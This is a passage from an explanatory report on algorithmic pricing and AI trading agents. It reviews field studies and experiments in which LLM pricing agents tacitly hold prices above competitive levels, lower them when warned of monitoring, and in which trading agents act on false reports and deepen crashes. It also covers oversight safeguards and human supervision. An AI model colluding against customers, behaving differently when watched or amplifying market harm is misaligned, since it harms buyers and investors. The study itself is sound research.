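A high price lasts only if cutting it isn't profitable. If both stations use fast software, each can match the other's cut before many drivers have switched. If a person sets prices at one of them, the other station can gain by cutting its price, because it wins customers until that person reacts. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that when both stations in a pair had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Margins began to rise only about a year after both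 had adopted it, perhaps because the programs needed time to learn.

The size of the average effect depends on how the economists identify adopters. In the draft, they used three measures instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the average rise in margins at 9%. It is also unclear whether rival stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations across Germany adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If both rivals used it, the high prices might reflect its design more than anything the two copies learned about each other.

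*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can cause prices to rise without any coordination. A slower seller gains little from cutting its price if it knows that a rival will instantly undercut whatever it charges. The German data don't support this theory for local petrol markets, where margins stayed the same when only one station adopted a pricing algorithm.

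### Price wars and resets on Amazon

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, collected sellers' prices and identified which sellers used pricing software. According to Northeastern University, where they did the research, Amazon was much more likely to give these sellers the "buy box", the part of a product page with the main purchase button, even though their prices could be higher. Website Magazine's *The Buy Box and Algorithmic Pricing in Focus* reported Wilson as saying that 60% of them charged more than the lowest available price. These findings don't establish that the software raised prices, because sellers with good ratings or fast delivery may be able to charge more and may also be more likely to buy software.

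Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* is better evidence of cause because it compares prices before and after sellers on an e-commerce platform began using repricing tools. At first, these sellers cut their own prices by about 17% and market prices fell by almost 10%, which helped customers.

Sellers whose bots keep undercutting one another lose money, so repricing companies developed "resetting" strategies. The software undercuts rivals but regularly returns to a high price to try to get them to follow. A rival bot with a simple undercutting rule does follow, because it is programmed only to stay slightly below the other price. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised market prices by 11.4%.

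If both estimates applied to the same product, they would nearly cancel out, since 0.903 × 1.114 is about 1.006. Customers would lose the first bots' discount but pay hardly more than before. Resetting was still rare in the data, but Musolff's model predicts that if it became common, the average price could eventually reach the monopoly level, the price a single seller would charge.

Resetting also requires no machine learning. People designed it to end price wars, and a seller can switch it on. Bramante tested commercial repricing tools by competing against them with a purpose-built program, and found that the tools were often simpler than expected but could still behave collusively under some conditions.

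Learning programs may even settle on prices below the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Zhao and Berman show that this can happen when sellers also compete for advertising and customers find it hard to search. This is probably because sellers spend less on advertising when their programs learn not to outbid each other, and can pass some of the saving on to customers.

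### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in 2024. According to the complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords gave RealPage nonpublic information about their rents and lease terms, which the company used to train and run the software. The government also alleged that the software had features designed to limit rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

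This differs from the suspected behavior of the petrol stations, whose programs could each have learned from public prices. Clark and Ershov compare the conduct alleged in such lawsuits to "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier without dealing with each other directly.

RealPage and the U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, and a judge still had to approve the terms, Newsday reported. Under the proposal, live recommendations could use only a landlord's own data and public information, according to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. Some training data had to be at least a year old, and the software could accept its own recommendations automatically only if the landlord had opted in, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into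 Rent*. The settlement also required a court-appointed monitor. The terms were to last seven years, or four if the department decided it no longer needed to supervise the company, according to Reed Smith, a law firm. Lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action continued.

Because the government settled, its case did not establish whether the software had raised rents, or by how much. One critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The German study partly supports this objection, because a ban on nonpublic data would not have changed the data available to the stations' software.

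### How a program learns not to cut prices

Nobody can look inside the German software, but experimenters can build a market and watch programs learn in it. Calvano and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for this research by having two programs compete using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the result. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating, and they learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

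Later experimenters reused the same market. Each item costs $1 to make, and a cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92. The profits below are calculated from the experiment's demand formula, for one round with 100 potential customers:

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
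|---|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.47 | $1.92 | $37 | $12 |
| $1.92 | $1.47 | $12 | $37 |
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |

After each round, a Q-learning program updates its estimate for the price it has just tried:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, the discount factor, sets how much it values the next round's profit relative to this round's. The estimates depend on the prices in the previous round, so the program can learn to respond differently after a rival's cut. If the two sellers could choose only between $1.47 and $1.92, learning might go like this:

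1. Both programs start by choosing prices mostly at random.
2. A finds that cutting its price while B's is high earns $37 instead of $34. B finds that matching the cut earns $22 instead of $12, so both prices end up low.
3. The programs still try random prices occasionally. Sometimes both try $1.92 at once, and each earns $34.
4. A cuts its price again and earns $37, but B matches the cut and A's profit drops to $22. A's estimate for cutting now includes the poor rounds that follow.
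5. The programs experiment less and less, and both keep the high price because their estimates for cutting have fallen below those for holding.

Over four rounds, A earns $136 by holding the high price. If A cuts its price once, B matches the cut for two rounds, and both then return to $1.92, A earns $37 + $22 + $22 + $34 = $115. If B is too slow to react during the four rounds, A earns $37 each round, or $148. A high price may therefore last between two fast programs but not when one seller is slow.

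Researchers still dispute whether Q-learning programs learn to punish. Lee cites work showing that similar prices can appear because the programs stop experimenting too early to find that a price cut would raise profits. Q-learning is also slow. Training usually counts as finished once the program's preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would take 27 years at ten price changes a day. Commercial software can shorten the process by training on past sales data first.

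### Language models as sellers

LLM agents don't need this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer were the first to test whether these agents would also keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design of their experiment and repeats part of it.

Fish and colleagues put two agents running GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Neither agent knew the demand formula or could communicate with the other. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. In both, they told the agent to maximize long-run profit. In the first, they added that it should not undermine profitability, and in the second, that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

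Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets of instructions, though neither mentioned collusion. With the first set, prices were often near the monopoly level and sometimes above it. To test whether the agents' notes affected their prices, the researchers restarted some runs from an earlier point and replaced the notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agents then charged more.

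The punishments were mild. With the first set of instructions, an agent charged only about 10 cents less in the next round for each dollar its rival's price was lower. The expectation of a price war may therefore have mattered more than any actual price war.

Garra got weaker results with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second set, the average price was below the competitive price. Apparently, a sentence that a shop owner might add to the instructions without much thought can determine whether customers overpay.

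### When the sellers are different

Most early experiments used identical programs, which makes coordination easier. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what happens when sellers differ. Their theory starts from the same comparison as the table of profits. If sellers punish any cut they detect by charging the competitive price forever, a seller will hold the high price only if

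δ ≥ G / (G + ρ × L)

Here G is the extra profit from one cut, L is the profit lost in each later round, and ρ is the chance that the rival detects the cut. In the table, G is $3 and L is $12. If the rival always detects a cut, δ must be at least 0.2, which means a seller must value a dollar next round at 20 cents or more. If the rival detects only a quarter of cuts, the threshold rises to 0.5. If it never detects them, no realistic amount of patience is enough.

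The researchers then ran ten trials of each combination, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They told patient agents to use a δ of 0.95 and impatient ones to consider only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| One agent unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
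| LLM agent and trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | $1.47 | 2% |
| LLM agent and Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller LLM | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Prices fell when the agents differed in patience, information or type of algorithm, but hardly changed when they differed in model size. The last three rows differ from the published percentages of 36%, 11% and 3% because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, which would normally be lower with more sellers. Measured against the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, four agents overcharged about as much as two, and even five kept prices well above the competitive level. The five had not settled on a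 stable price after 1,000 rounds, and their figure is the average of the lowest final prices, so it may understate what customers paid.

High prices also persisted more with another model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, with only five runs of each, pairs of agents with different patience averaged $2.00 and pairs with different information averaged $2.09. Both were lower than the $2.31 charged by two similar patient agents, but still above the monopoly price of $1.92.

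Lee tested whether rivals that use different companies' models would compete harder. Four sellers used cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, each run 20 times. Markets with only Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72% for only Gemini and 24% for only DeepSeek. Markets with only GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that too many customers bought nothing.

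On average, mixing the models did not significantly reduce the extra profit. Only the market with all four was significantly less profitable than the average single-model market. Among the three models that sustained profitable high prices, Gemini tended to charge the most but earned the least, because the others undercut it by a few cents. These results qualify the finding that different algorithms disrupt each other. An LLM and a Q-learning program may be too different to coordinate, but LLMs from two companies are often similar enough to do so.

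### What the agents can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Conventional learning programs nearly always drove the price down to around cost, though some needed millions of rounds. LLM agents did so only in certain setups.

When two agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round, prices stayed high and customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. Customers kept 95% in another setup, where the agents saw a summary of their own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose the probabilities a computer used to draw prices.

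The researchers changed the setup one piece at a time, in a market like Calvano's, to find out which change mattered. Drawing prices from probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the history each cut the excess roughly in half. This agrees with Keppo and colleagues' finding about unequal information.

But hiding prices did not always help. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that it could charge more, because the rival kept returning to a high price. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

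The study weakens the claim that LLM agents inevitably collude, but on balance it adds to the concern about collusion. Prices stayed high in a market where conventional programs usually compete, when the agents had information that petrol stations and online sellers can easily get. The first sellers to adopt LLM agents might still lower prices. Against four conventional learning programs, an LLM agent in the more competitive setup earned 71% to 72% of the profits, mainly by undercutting them. Amazon's early repricing tools also lowered prices before resetting pushed them up.

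### Testing remedies

Garra tried three remedies with DeepSeek agents that had the first set of instructions. Without a remedy, they charged $1.73 on average. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average to $1.58. Deducting a penalty from profits when prices stayed too high reduced it to $1.51, close to the competitive price of $1.47. Adding a third seller that chose prices at random around $1.47 reduced it to $1.33, which was below the competitive price of $1.38 for a market with three sellers. Each test had only seven runs.

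The penalty would be hard to copy in a real market because its formula used the exact competitive and monopoly prices. A regulator would have to estimate both from costs and demand, and could punish a firm that raised prices only because its costs had risen.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested enforcement in markets where two LLM agents choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% when a separate system watched the market and imposed published penalties. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

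Written bans sometimes work, though. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording, and a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction.

### Where the evidence agrees and what it leaves out

Both the field studies and the experiments found that high prices are easier to maintain when there are few sellers and they can respond quickly to each other, and that software can make competition stronger or weaker. The German study and Keppo and colleagues both found little or no price increase when a seller faced a very different kind of rival, but Lee's results suggest that customers aren't protected just because sellers buy their pricing software from different vendors.

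The evidence for learned collusion comes mainly from the experiments. Musolff studied rules that people had designed to raise prices, and RealPage's alleged scheme used shared private data. The German stations are the best real-world candidate, but the economists inferred from prices both that stations had adopted algorithms and that the algorithms had learned to collude.

The experiments leave out several things that could bring prices down. Most fix the number of sellers, so high profits can't attract new ones. Garra's entrant shows how much entry could matter, though it joined by design, not in response to high profits. Opening a petrol station is also much harder than opening an online shop. Keppo and colleagues tested at most five sellers, while many online products have more.

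No person overrides the programs in these experiments either. In practice, a manager might cut prices to clear stock, or stop a program from starting a price war that would have helped customers. Clark and Ershov report that software vendors say most users let the programs run without intervention, but vendors have a reason to advertise this. The field data include the effects of entry and overrides but don't separate them. They also predate the use of LLM agents.

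### Small overcharges and absurd prices

In the 2021 draft of the German study, petrol prices rose by about 4 cents a litre when both stations in a pair adopted pricing software. A driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay €2 more and probably never notice. If the two stations together sold 5 million litres a year, an invented but modest figure, their customers would pay an extra €200,000. The book about flies was nearly the opposite case, since its price reached millions of dollars but nobody seems to have bought it.

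This feedback loop is not amplification in the strict sense, because it needs no initial error. The book's price kept climbing because neither bot checked whether anyone was buying, but a program that learns from profit is likely to stop raising prices once it loses too many customers. Its prices may therefore never reach a simple ceiling, which would have stopped the booksellers' bots.

The retailers whose goods sold for a penny lost money and complained within hours. When software keeps prices high, the sellers are best placed to notice, but they benefit from it and have little reason to stop it.

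## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

An LLM agent that misreads a headline or a falling price may sell, which lowers the price every other trader sees. Researchers can't yet tell from real trading records how often this happens. Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that no available data show which traders rely on which algorithms. Goldstein and other researchers therefore build artificial markets and let programs trade in them.

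### How a simulated market works

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used a simple market with one asset, whose true value the researchers controlled. LLM traders saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly unreliable estimate of the true value, then decided how much to buy or sell. Noise traders bought and sold at random, like people who trade for reasons unrelated to value. After each round, the price changed by this rule:

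new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

Here δ sets how strongly orders move the price, so it is high when liquidity is low. If ten traders together try to buy 40 more shares than they try to sell, the price rises by $2 when δ is 0.5 and by $4 when δ is 1.

The researchers then changed the true value abruptly to see how well the price would follow. They raised the value from $100 to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and cut it to $90 after two thirds.

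If the traders buy an average of λ shares for every dollar by which the price is too low, and each share bought raises the price by δ dollars, each round of trading multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ. This multiplier, the gain of the loop, determines whether they correct a wrong price. With λ at 1.5 and δ at 0.5, the gain is 0.25, so a $20 gap shrinks to $5 in one round. In a less liquid market, where δ is 1.5, the gain is −1.25, and the same traders overshoot by more each round.

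### Errors that don't average out

A crowd of traders can set a good price even if each of them is unreliable, because one trader's error tends to offset another's. This works poorly if they all make the same error. Ross and colleagues use a standard formula for the variance of the average error, a measure of how widely it scatters around zero:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

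N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same because it doesn't contain N.

Suppose each trader is typically wrong by $10, so σ² is 100. The table shows the typical error of the average, which is the square root of its variance:

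| Traders | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 4 | $5.00 | $7.21 |
| 16 | $2.50 | $6.32 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $6.05 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $6.00 |

To measure ρ, the correlation between models' errors, in real models, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed from each model's orders the part explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a ρ of about 0.48, so any number of such models would average out errors no better than about two independent traders.

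The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by a general knowledge and reasoning test or by users' ratings of chatbots. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but seven of the eight models that Ross and colleagues list can form only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out an effect. In Lee's pricing experiments, mixing models from different companies also did little to make sellers compete.

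The link with capability also needs some caution, because the 21 pairs aren't independent observations; each model appears in six of them. What remained of the orders also wasn't necessarily error. The scenarios varied the recent price trend and analysts' views too, so two models that both responded sensibly to an analyst would count as correlated. Capable models may therefore act alike partly because they are right about the same things.

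### Sound information and false commentary

In the simulated market, acting alike was an advantage as long as the information was sound. Ross and colleagues tested three models, one at a time, alongside noise traders. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of LLM traders rose. With only LLM traders, the average gap between the price and the true value in settled periods was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

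Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but left the largest gap, apparently because it traded more cautiously. It bought about 1.15 shares for each dollar of mispricing, compared with Gemini's 1.51.

The researchers then gave every agent the same eight market comments in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the agents still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. When all the comments claimed that the agents' estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure, the pricing error in markets with only LLM traders rose to five to seven times that in markets with only noise traders.

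Every order moved the price toward the true value with the mixed comments, but with the false ones, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. Most of Sonnet's orders therefore made the price less accurate.

The size of the error mostly reflects how wrong the commentary was. Agents that fully believed it would value a $100 asset at about $77 to $80. At full participation, every trader had read the comments, so there was no one else who might have bought the asset at the low price. No version of the experiment gave each agent a different false story, so it can't separate the harm of sharing information from the harm of believing something false. Each false-commentary market also ran only three times.

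The claim that better models create riskier markets combines two findings. More capable models gave more similar answers in the scenarios, and similar answers did damage in a misinformed market. Only three models traded in the market, so there is little direct evidence that greater capability made the damage worse.

### Selling into a fall

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied sudden crashes instead of lasting errors. They first tested how three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, would manage 300 shares. Each model answered 324 questions that varied the recent price change, whether the position had already lost money, and whether there was an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation.

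After the report, Gemini and DeepSeek sold everything every time, and Luna did so in 77% of cases. The three differed more when only the price had changed. Luna never traded. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price fell 6% and it was already losing money.

The researchers then built a market in which hundreds of simple agents traded according to the measured probabilities. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading system takes to reason. The asset was always worth $100. The market also had value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

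This rule gives a simple estimate of how far the price falls in a crash. A program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes sells about 733 a second, and the value traders buy at that rate when the price is about $9.17 too low (733 / 80). This agrees with the 9.2% fall in the simulation without agents. If 400 agents also sell a total of 120,000 shares within four minutes, they add 500 a second, and the fall grows to about 15%.

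The actual fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was 17.3%, probably because each agent sold its whole position in one order and some of the orders arrived in bunches. Wang and Saxena ran each of these markets 50 times. The table gives the average of the largest falls:

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
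| Moderate selling program | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Large selling program | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The false report caused prices to fall by at least 5% in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they used. The agents only had to respond to the same news at about the same time, much like the robotaxis that all entered a closed lane, so no feedback loop was needed. DeepSeek agents' response to falling prices does form a loop, because each sale makes another more likely. Luna agents did not respond this way, so they could start a crash but not deepen it.

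Faster agents made the loop worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, the large selling program led to a fall of 35.9%. The value traders had less time to absorb one round of sales before the next began.

In the runs where agents caused a crash after a false report, the price typically recovered within minutes, whereas Ross and colleagues found a persistent error. The results differ mainly because Wang and Saxena's value traders knew the true value and never read the news, so they always bought when the price fell below that value.

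### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena also tested three safeguards. The first automatically froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the LLM. The second capped each agent's holdings and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. The third let an agent act on a report only if a second source confirmed it.

| Safeguard, with 400 DeepSeek agents | False report | Moderate selling program | Large selling program |
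|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze and the hard limits together removed nearly all the harm that the agents had added. Neither depends on the model's judgment, so they also work when the model acts on false information. Checking a second source prevented only the crashes that began with news, and the check has to be reliable. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the false report still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

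The effect of a loss limit depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. The researchers also tried a version that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss instead of stopping it from trading. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Cryptocurrency liquidations can spread in the same way.

The freeze also sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. With 400 Gemini agents, which trade more in quiet markets, it did so an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. A less sensitive threshold reduced this to 1.5 and still prevented the crashes.

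In the simulation, safeguards helped investors even when the bad news was true, a case where they might be expected to trap people in a falling share. Without safeguards, 400 agents responded to an 8% fall in the share's true value by pushing the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and many of their owners sold near the bottom.

These safeguards are rare in published designs. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that could halt without consulting the LLM. Seven had released their code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. But these are research prototypes, and none of the released code could send orders to a real market. Companies that sell trading agents may have added their own limits.

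### Reasons to expect less trouble

Some experiments suggest that LLM agents could make markets calmer. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used LLMs in place of people to repeat classic laboratory studies of herding, which means ignoring one's own information and copying earlier traders. The models relied mainly on their own information and herded less than people had, although instructions to maximize profit could lead them to follow others when that was the better choice.

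This is consistent with Ross and colleagues, whose agents acted alike because they had read the same comments, not because they copied one another. Agents that don't copy others can still act alike if they get the same information and process it similarly. The Federal Reserve result is reassuring about bubbles in which people buy because others are buying, but less so about a false report that reaches everyone.

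How often LLM agents act on false news also varies widely. Wang and Saxena replayed several hoaxes that had moved real markets. In two of them, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, cites another experiment in which 26.7% of fake news items changed a trade.

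People also fall for hoaxes. In 2000, long before LLMs existed, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. In Wang and Saxena's market, a false report lowers the price by only 0.1% without AI agents, so almost all the selling has to come from them. This helps isolate the agents' effect but understates how strongly human traders react to false news.

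The simulated crashes also depended on timing. In the main version, every agent worked on a four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false report crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still in 97% of runs with 600. Mixing the three models made little difference to crashes caused by the report, but it reduced the fall after the large selling program from 17.3% to 12.8%, because the Luna agents did not join in the selling.

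The simulated market was also small. The program behind the 9.2% fall sold shares worth about $22 million, whereas the one in the 2010 flash crash sold contracts worth about $4.1 billion. In a simulated market five times as liquid, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts that AI agents managed at the US broker Robinhood by September 2026, but those 1,500 agents would all have to hold the same share and decide in the same way. Such a crash is therefore more plausible in a thinly traded share than in the whole stock market.

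### Speculators that learn to move prices

The agents in these crashes lose money for their owners, but Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji studied programs that profit from making a market work worse. These programs speculate on private information about an asset's value. They use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, rather than LLMs.

Speculators who trade heavily on their information quickly move the price toward the true value, which leaves less profit for all of them. In the first experiment, the programs learned, without communicating, to trade less heavily, so prices contained less information and liquidity was lower.

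Why they did this depended on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the programs learned that if one traded aggressively, it would push the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade aggressively too. When there was a lot, they gave up aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, the programs competed.

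*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same three economists, lets the AI speculators plan ahead. It also adds investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, whom Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls "positive-feedback investors". When the asset's value rises, the AI speculators buy together and push the price above that value. The positive-feedback investors then buy too, and the AI speculators sell to them before the price falls back.

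So a real change in value becomes a larger change in price, even though no program has made an error. The safeguards that Wang and Saxena tested might not help much here, because the programs are not losing money and the price may not fall sharply until after they have sold.

Goldstein expects the results to carry over to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in an experiment. This is a fair point about Q-learning programs, but what they learn depends on the market they train in. The programs can profit from trend followers only if the market has enough of them and other traders don't correct the price first.

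The argument is weaker for LLMs, which may recognize a test. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a famous 2013 hoax in its original wording, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and usually identified the hoax when it didn't sell. After they changed one name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Testing only the original wording would have made Gemini look much better at judging news than it was.

### Has an LLM agent caused a real crash?

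No regulator or exchange appears to have traced a market crash to LLM agents. Blog posts describe a "47-second" crash in March 2026 and a "February Wick", but there seems to be no official record of either. The programs in the 2010 flash crash and the cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025 followed fixed rules.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risk that AI traders pose to financial stability in his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, the reporter Les Commons wrote in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

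Hall's latest warning, in November 2026, was that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the full committee had also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

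These warnings are about what agents could do, and the experiments make each one plausible. The Bank of England is running its own simulations, focused on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because such a crash would be hard to recognize. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts in the 2010 crash by how they traded, but an account's trades don't show whether an LLM, a simpler program or a person chose them. A broker that offers special accounts for AI agents could identify those accounts, but not the agents that customers connect to ordinary accounts themselves.

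Even if investigators found the right account, they might not be able to explain its trades. Ren and colleagues note that exchange and broker records show what an agent ordered but no longer why. An investigator at Knight Capital could read the old code and see that it had lost its counter. An LLM agent's reasons aren't written in code like this, and its own explanation may be wrong. It may also act on something false stored in its memory days earlier, give a different answer to the same question, or run on a model the vendor has since updated.

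None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision. Their review also cites a test, outside finance, of methods for diagnosing failures in groups of cooperating AI agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive mistake in only 14.2%.

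## Whether human supervisors catch errors in time

A common remedy for software that makes errors worse is to keep a person in charge of it. Uber's test car, Citigroup's trading desk and Waymo's robotaxis all had human supervisors who did not catch the errors in time. Most of the systematic evidence on supervisors comes from driving, where researchers can time a person's reaction to a fraction of a second.

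### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the main objection to relying on human supervisors. Bainbridge considered industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stepped in when something went wrong. Engineers who want to eliminate operators because they see them as unreliable still leave them every task the engineers can't work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and automation takes away the practice that would prepare operators for them.

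An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and undershoots. Someone who has only watched for months may have lost this skill, and may make the process swing when it is already in trouble. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current situation, because there is no time to observe the process first. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing.

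Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Bainbridge argued that when a computer makes decisions because it is faster and more accurate than people, a human supervisor cannot check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

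Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and did not run an experiment. But the argument has a consequence that simple arithmetic makes clear:

harmful errors = errors the system makes × share the supervisor misses

A more reliable system can let more errors through if its driver comes to trust it and pays less attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mediocre system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and a wary driver misses 1% of them, or one error. A better system makes only 10, but its more trusting driver misses 20%, or two errors. Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly attention falls as reliability rises.

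### Three jobs called oversight

"Human oversight" can mean watching a system continuously, answering its questions, or stopping it after an alarm. These jobs give a person very different information and amounts of time:

| Job | What the person knows | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Watching continuously | What is happening on the road or screen, but often not what the system has detected or plans to do | From when the danger becomes visible, often a few seconds in a car |
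| Answering when the system asks | Whatever the system sends with its question | As long as the system can safely wait |
| Stopping the system after an alarm | What the alarm reports, often without the cause | None to spare, because the harm may already be growing |

A person watching the system can miss an error by looking away, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. Answering the system's questions requires less vigilance, but the answer can be wrong, as the remote assistant's "No" was in Austin, and the system has to detect when it needs help. NHTSA (2026) describes crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system more capable than Autopilot, in which the software did not detect that glare or something else was impairing its cameras, or alerted the driver only just before impact. In each of these crashes, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected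 it.

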